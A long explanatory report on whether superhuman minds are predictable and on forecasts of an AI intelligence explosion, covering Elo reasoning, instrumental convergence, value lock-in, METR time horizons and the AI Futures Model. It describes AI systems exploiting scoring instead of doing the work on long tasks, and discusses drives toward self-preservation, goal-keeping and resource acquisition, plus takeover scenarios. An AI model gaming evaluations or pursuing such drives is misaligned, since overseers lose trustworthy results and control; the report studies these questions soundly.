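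Hanson rejected the comparison with a goldfish, which he thought can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. He argued that people can think abstractly and that human language can express ideas about almost anything, so even if the best account of a superhuman mind required new concepts, somebody could explain them to us. Sullivan made a similar point with computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do things that one with four kilobytes can't, but both are computers, whereas a wristwatch is not. He thought people and superhuman minds would differ in the way the two computers do, not in the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

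This is a fair reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but it doesn't show that people could predict them. A beginner can understand a brilliant chess move once a grandmaster explains it, but would not have found it beforehand. Nielsen himself warned that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that people might get a few simple things right about minds they could not understand at all. His example was a butterfly, which has no idea what people are but treats them as large animals to avoid, and this usually works. But the insects that now live alongside people are the ones whose instincts happened to work around them. Dodos also had a simple model of the animals around them, that nothing large was dangerous, and it failed completely when sailors arrived.

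In his replies, Vinge noted that critics objected to unknowability more than to any other part of his argument. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's reasoning. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but for several years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a person's, but it would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious processing, so the mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge was prepared to defend the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death.

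That satisfied Hanson that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he had little objection to the milder phrase. Another member of the list argued that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Mitchell Porter ended up joking that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin, and nobody in the exchange had worked out how much of a posthuman's behavior people could predict.

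### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess gives an idea of what lies in between. The Elo ratings that researchers use to track chess programs also yield a forecast when two players meet:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91 points a game. In a match of ten games without draws, the stronger player would win a majority about 99.9% of the time. If a spectator can guess each of her moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion. The spectator can therefore be nearly certain who will win the match, but has almost no chance of predicting all her moves in a game of that length.

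By 2008, Yudkowsky's view had changed considerably since "Mu". In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagined watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. He was too weak a player to tell the two apart, so in any position he would have guessed the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov was better therefore affected only his forecast of the result, not his forecasts of the moves. The forecast of the result had real content because it could turn out wrong.

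You can expect different results against two players even if you would forecast their moves identically. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely should worry you if Deep Blue makes it, because it is probably a good move for reasons you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

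In what Arbital calls *Vingean uncertainty*, observers grow less sure of an agent's exact actions as it becomes more intelligent, but more sure of where those actions will lead. Vinge is right that people can't predict Deep Blue's exact moves, but they can still predict the result of the game.

The result is predictable only under certain conditions, however, which Yudkowsky states in another example. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, but only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads. A reader commented that there is nothing mysterious about this, because a thermostat set to 20°C also lets one predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. In both cases the prediction depends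 on knowing the goal, since somebody who can't see the thermostat's setting can't predict the temperature, however reliable the device is.

The need to know a mind's goal is easy to overlook in chess because the rules supply the goal. The Elo formula's predictions apply only when both players are trying to win. If a grandmaster is playing her six-year-old son and wants him to enjoy the game, she may lose on purpose, and her skill makes her more likely to succeed. The formula also relies on thousands of earlier games, and nobody has a comparable record of superhuman minds acting in the world.

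Greater intelligence can make the future easier or harder to predict. If observers know what a very capable agent wants, its power gives them reason to expect that outcome. If they don't, its power makes prediction harder, because it could bring about many more outcomes than a weaker agent could. Premise 4 depends largely on how much people can know about what superhuman minds would want, or how well they can predict without knowing it.

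### What might stay predictable

#### Physical limits

Besides Kurzweil's limits on computing, Nielsen gave two others that would apply to a superhuman mind, the speed of light and a 1982 theorem that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may well be able to work out other limits from the physics they already have.

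There are also limits to how well any mind can predict. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. A superhuman mind that could measure the position a million times more precisely would be able to predict fewer than nine additional bounces. It might still be able to control where the ball ends up by tilting the table or rebuilding the machine, even if it couldn't predict the ball's path.

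Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure its success. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear exceptions, but warned in reply to the physicist Gregory Benford that some barriers people think are fixed may be misconceptions. The well-tested limits are probably safe to rely on, but like Kurzweil's, they only rule futures out.

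#### Aims that serve almost any goal

One way to predict a machine whose goals are unknown is to look for aims that would help with nearly any goal. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them if it is still running next year and has more computers, and a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips can make more of them under the same conditions. Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom's list of such aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

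If the thesis is right, people can predict something about a superhuman agent without knowing its final goal. Arbital compares this to finding a huge alien machine. Engineers who saw superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables were for moving electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Bostrom had made such a forecast in 1998, when he predicted that superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

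In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis. He asked what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some bias towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

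Gallow's result weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it entirely. The result also rests on the artificial assumption that an AI's desires are chosen at random, when developers will train systems for particular purposes. Many ambitious, long-term purposes would make extra resources useful, while a system whose only goal was to answer one question by noon on one computer would have little use for them. So the thesis supports a conditional forecast about agents with large, open-ended goals. Even then, as Bostrom accepted, such an agent might pursue resources or safety in ways people would never think of.

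#### Competition

Economists can often predict what will happen in a market without knowing what each buyer and seller is thinking. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Max More pointed out that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation to change the physical world, so at first it would have to work largely at the pace of slower organisations.

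Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to forecast in this way. It assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software, which Hanson calls *ems*, before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI. An em can do a person's job, and its owner can copy it cheaply. Suppose running an em costs a dollar an hour and employers pay twenty. Making more copies is then profitable until competition pushes wages down to little more than a dollar. Hanson uses reasoning like this to work out what a whole society would look like. Most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, they typically think about a thousand times as fast as humans, and the economy doubles every month or so.

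The book is good evidence that people can analyze even an extremely strange world. It is weaker evidence about premise 4, because ems have human minds. Hanson could draw on much research about how people work, compete and form groups, but far less of it would apply to minds of another kind. His starting assumption also looks less likely than it did in 2016, since AI has advanced through language models while brain emulation has lagged far behind.

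Supply and demand would apply to stranger minds too, provided there were many of them and none could take whatever it wanted. If a single system became dominant, as Bostrom suspected might happen, there would be no competition to reason about, and a forecaster would again have to work out what that system wanted.

#### Chosen values

People will build the first superhuman minds, so they may be able to choose those minds' values. In 1998 Bostrom argued that this could make the far future unusually predictable. He imagined a small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that the creators of superintelligence might plausibly hold. Once the world was on a track, the superintelligence would steadily rearrange matter to realise that track's values as fully as possible, so a forecaster would only have to predict the values.

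In a 2022 paper on AI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them competently for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want other things, whereas software can be copied exactly and checked against the original. If this argument is right, the centuries after such a lock-in might be easier to forecast, in broad outline, than the decade before it.

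Forecasters would struggle to know in advance what values a superintelligence will have. Bostrom assumed in his forecast that its creators would know how to give it the values they intend, but he allowed that a serious mistake could leave it with others. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the meaning of goals people imposed on an AI might change as it developed. Forecasters also have to know who the creators will be, which is a question about politics and business that an intelligence explosion could leave little time to study. Knowing the values would still not be enough to predict the details. Bostrom pointed out that even if a superintelligence set out to maximize pleasure, people might be unable to work out what the universe would look like or what it would be like to live in it.

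### Which questions lose their answers

Premise 4 is true for questions about exact actions. People could not expect to predict what a superhuman mind would invent, how it would win a conflict or what argument it would use to persuade someone. Forecasts that depend on such details would fail, including most forecasts of when a particular technology will arrive, because the date depends on which methods the designers find.

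Questions about outcomes are harder to classify. People can still answer them when they have good reasons to believe that a capable agent has a certain goal, or that many agents are competing under stable rules. The answers are only as good as those reasons. Without such reasons, people could still say what is physically impossible and, less confidently, that an agent with large ambitions will want resources.

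Even forecasts that have nothing to do with minds may become less secure. Astronomers can predict a total eclipse of the Sun on 16 July 2186, but their forecast depends on gravity and on the assumption that nobody will be both able and willing to move the Moon. Somebody in 1700 could take that assumption for granted when forecasting an eclipse in 1900. As a superhuman civilisation becomes able to change more things, more forecasts depend on what it wants.

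The premise that people can't predict minds smarter than their own is too strong if it means that they could foresee nothing useful. People can't predict the moves of an agent more intelligent than they are, but they could predict the result if they knew its goals. Designers might be able to influence those goals before the agent exists.

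## How forecasters handle a possible break in AI trends

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion still publish dates for it. They extrapolate a trend up to the point where AI takes over AI research, then rely on a model of how AI would speed up its own development. They first have to interpret recent changes in the trend, because two of the most widely used measures of AI progress began rising faster in 2024.

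### Trends that have already changed slope

The newsletter Understanding AI gives these values for METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI system completes half the time:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. Fits to more models show a similar speedup. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, based on models released since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit as of October 2026 puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.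 The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and about sevenfold at the newer one.

The best models have now reached the limit of METR's tasks, so the tasks can no longer show whether progress sped up again during 2026. Results on the longest tasks are also the least reliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. In such cases, the system typically exploits the scoring instead of doing the work.

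Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of several dozen benchmarks, rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves for describing AI capability data, including a single straight line, two separate straight lines for different kinds of model, an exponential, and a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They did this for four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

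On three of the measures, the two straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth. A six-month test is also too short to show whether an acceleration will continue for years.

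Self-improvement probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code in January 2025, months after both measures had sped up. Developers had meanwhile begun to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and to let them use more computing power on each question. Epoch's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have prioritized, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from training that resembles the tests.

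The speedup that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025 is a better candidate for a break. It was still hard to see in the spring of 2026, when Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much. By November, METR was attributing most of the speedup to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speedup began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but they would not explain why it lasted.

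Ord reads the public scores differently, and Rodriguez calls his reading the strongest objection she has seen. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After adjusting for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check. If Ord is right, much of the apparent acceleration was a single jump, and a forecaster who extended the steeper trend would predict too much progress.

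### Inside the AI Futures Model

The most detailed public attempt to forecast AI progress through a break in past trends is the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in December 2025. In the model's three stages, AI first takes over coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researchers, and finally improves itself until it far surpasses people.

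The first stage ends with the *Automated Coder*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At a later milestone, AI can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

Progress in the model depends on computing power, the number of human researchers and how much AI helps them. The model combines hardware and software progress into *effective compute*. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The modellers must estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, which nobody can measure in advance.

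At first the forecasters relied on METR's time horizon. They chose a horizon that an Automated Coder would probably have and worked out when the trend would reach it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A forecast also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. METR has put some leading models' 80% time horizon at three to four hours. Suppose the best model's horizon was 3.5 hours in spring 2026. Nine doublings would bring it to about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. If every doubling took four months, that would take 36 months. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 24 and a half months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The first few doublings would look almost the same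 in both cases.

Partly because people disagree so much about that shape, the AI Futures Project added two further methods in August 2026. In the first, the modellers extend the relation between the leading company's annual revenue and Epoch's index, with revenue so far growing tenfold for every 15 points, and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. In the second, which they prefer, they extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers, using the speed-up factor minus one, so no speed-up counts as 0 and a factor of 2 counts as 1.

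Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19. This table gives the result and shows what happens when one guess changes:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
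| Kokotajlo's central guesses | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs a factor of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast today | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound because it comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. Programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The five-month doubling time is partly a judgement. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthens that to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. Staff probably exaggerate, but if they always exaggerate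 the excess by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

This simple version is an ordinary extrapolation. In the full model, the excess begins to double faster as AI approaches full automation of coding. After that, much depends on the ability to pick experiments worth running, which the modellers call research taste. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, recently raised his estimate of how many times better a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's from 3.7 to 4. If AI acquires that taste quickly, it can make more progress with the same computers.

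Until August, developers in the model could benefit from better algorithms without first training a new system on them. The modellers now simulate the leading company's training runs, which makes a very fast explosion less likely. The need to train a new system first is Ord's point about generation time, and its earlier absence shows how an omission can go unnoticed in a careful model.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, thought the output was overconfident. He cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and assumed a one-in-four chance that unknown obstacles would stretch the next stage to at least six months. Lifland moved his dates for the Automated Coder later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but shortened his estimates for the stages after it because AI might also automate work on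 hardware.

### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder have moved earlier since the model came out:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half. Newer models had stayed on the faster trend. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who expected automated research even sooner and had stood by their predictions.

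A forecast that moves by 18 months after one quarter's news is fragile, though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because his three methods agreed closely. He calls the results independent, but he guessed the inputs to all three himself. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, and concede that they may still have favoured their existing views. They now make their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law would not count against those forecasts.

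Other forecasters updated their predictions after METR's November findings. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt called the result a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that an AI company will build superintelligence within a year. These forecasts assume that progress will keep accelerating, well beyond a single doubling of its pace.

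### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo's group also forecasts by writing a detailed story and seeing how closely events follow it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their research, with an intelligence explosion in 2027. Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed. The blog's author contributed to *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

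In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are combined. The project calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo thought a 60% pace would mean early 2028.

They judged the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, to be very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate because it predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects, which generally had not happened. The biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. They did well on the gap between American and Chinese models, predicting about six months when Epoch's index suggests four.

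By August, the speed-up in AI research was further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most other measures were. Three months later, METR's report suggested that it was ahead. Rodriguez notes that the scenario does not reach the speed-up METR found until early 2027, which would put Anthropic a few months ahead of schedule.

The authors grade their own work, using measures they chose. Even a perfect grade would so far be weak evidence for the intelligence explosion, because the events they can check come before it. A scenario with the same predictions for 2025 and 2026, followed by a long plateau, would have scored equally well.

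### Experts who expect a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

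Different definitions probably explain little of the gap, because both are demanding. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the AI Futures Project's milestone requires it to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Forecasters could give very different dates because some expect a break in the trend and others don't. Suppose two people agree that, at the present pace, AI is 20 years of progress away from some goal. If the pace stays constant, AI reaches the goal in 2046. If the pace doubles immediately and then stays constant, the date is 2036. If it doubles every two years from now on, the date is 2032. The two could therefore agree about every current system and still give dates 14 years apart.

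Expecting a break also changes which other disagreements matter. Suppose the goal is 40 years of progress away instead of 20. At a constant pace, the date moves from 2046 to 2066. If the pace doubles every two years, the date moves by less than two years, to 2034. For someone who expects a strong feedback loop, the forecast therefore depends less on how far AI still has to go than on whether the loop will work.

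A median date does not show how each expert reached it, so this calculation cannot measure how much of the real gap comes from expectations about a break. Some panelists may think today's systems are further from the goal. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it does not show that the experts are wrong about an explosion, because they could be underestimating a steady trend.

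### Planning with scenarios

Forecasters who cannot tell whether a trend will break can still work out what would follow if it did. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and ask readers to imagine the past century's advances arriving at that pace while human institutions keep working at their usual speed.

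The first nuclear weapons came 23 years before the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had a little over two years, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to 31 hours. Forecasters can use this exercise to identify decisions that would become hard to make in time, even if the factor of ten is wrong. It doesn't provide a date or probability for an intelligence explosion.

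In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted several possible paths for American income per person to 2050. In one, income follows its historical trend. In another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, which leaves income about 3% above the trend. Two more paths show a singularity. In the benign case, machines end scarcity and income shoots upwards, and in the other, humanity becomes extinct and income falls to zero.

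The economists saw little evidence for either extreme and thought the small boost more reasonable. Their chart is useful because the paths start from the same point, so no one can tell from past income alone which one the country is on. But the chart has no path between a modest boost and the end of the economy as people know it, and a planner would probably care most about that middle range.

Other groups build scenarios more systematically. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels began with 25 factors that could shape the path of AI, following the scenario methods of climate scientists and the oil company Shell. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the team kept revising its scenarios because AI kept changing.

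### What could warn of a break

A warning system that tracked only the pace of progress would have raised a false alarm when progress accelerated in 2024, so a useful one would also have to show why the pace was changing. Chan and colleagues propose tracking gains in algorithmic efficiency and the share of research contributions that AI produces. If both rose quickly while computing power and staff grew as before, self-improvement would be a likely cause. Ord suggests that a falling generation time would show that the self-improvement loop was getting faster.

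The kind of work AI takes over matters as well as the amount. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing the research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. AI already does most of the research, and people look at only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do. Decision-making has changed least, though in one Anthropic project agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If AI began to do so, that would be a stronger warning of a break in the trend than another rise in the share of code that AI writes.

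*AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI published a different kind of indicator in November 2026. The company released figures on how the *perplexity* of its models at the end of the main stage of training had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can't train for this measure as easily as for a benchmark of programming problems. But it doesn't capture anything they do to a model after the main stage of training, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from that later work.

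Most of these indicators depend on private data, so the companies would have to measure them or let someone else do it. Anthropic's reports show why outside measurement matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell how close the company was to the threshold.

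Each company now chooses what to disclose and how to measure it, so Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a common reporting standard. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require such reports, pay for independent measurement and perhaps place outside auditors inside some companies. These auditors could see figures that would help competitors if the companies published them.

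Even good measurements might come late. In the 17-month calculation, the pace goes from double to tenfold in only about seven and a half months. An investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would take a third of that time, before a government had even begun to discuss the result.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare now and activate their plans as evidence comes in. They recommend emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, exercises that simulate an intelligence explosion, and ways to verify that companies and countries are keeping to any agreement to slow down. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, so governments would have to start on them before any indicator gave a clear warning.

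Some of this preparation, such as writing an emergency plan, would do little harm if no explosion came. But a limit on how fast companies may improve their systems could delay medical treatments and other benefits. Officials could also abuse such a power, for example by slowing research at every company except one they favour. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They propose developing the tools first and imposing the limits only as evidence accumulates. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, but somebody still has to decide beforehand how much evidence would justify the limits.
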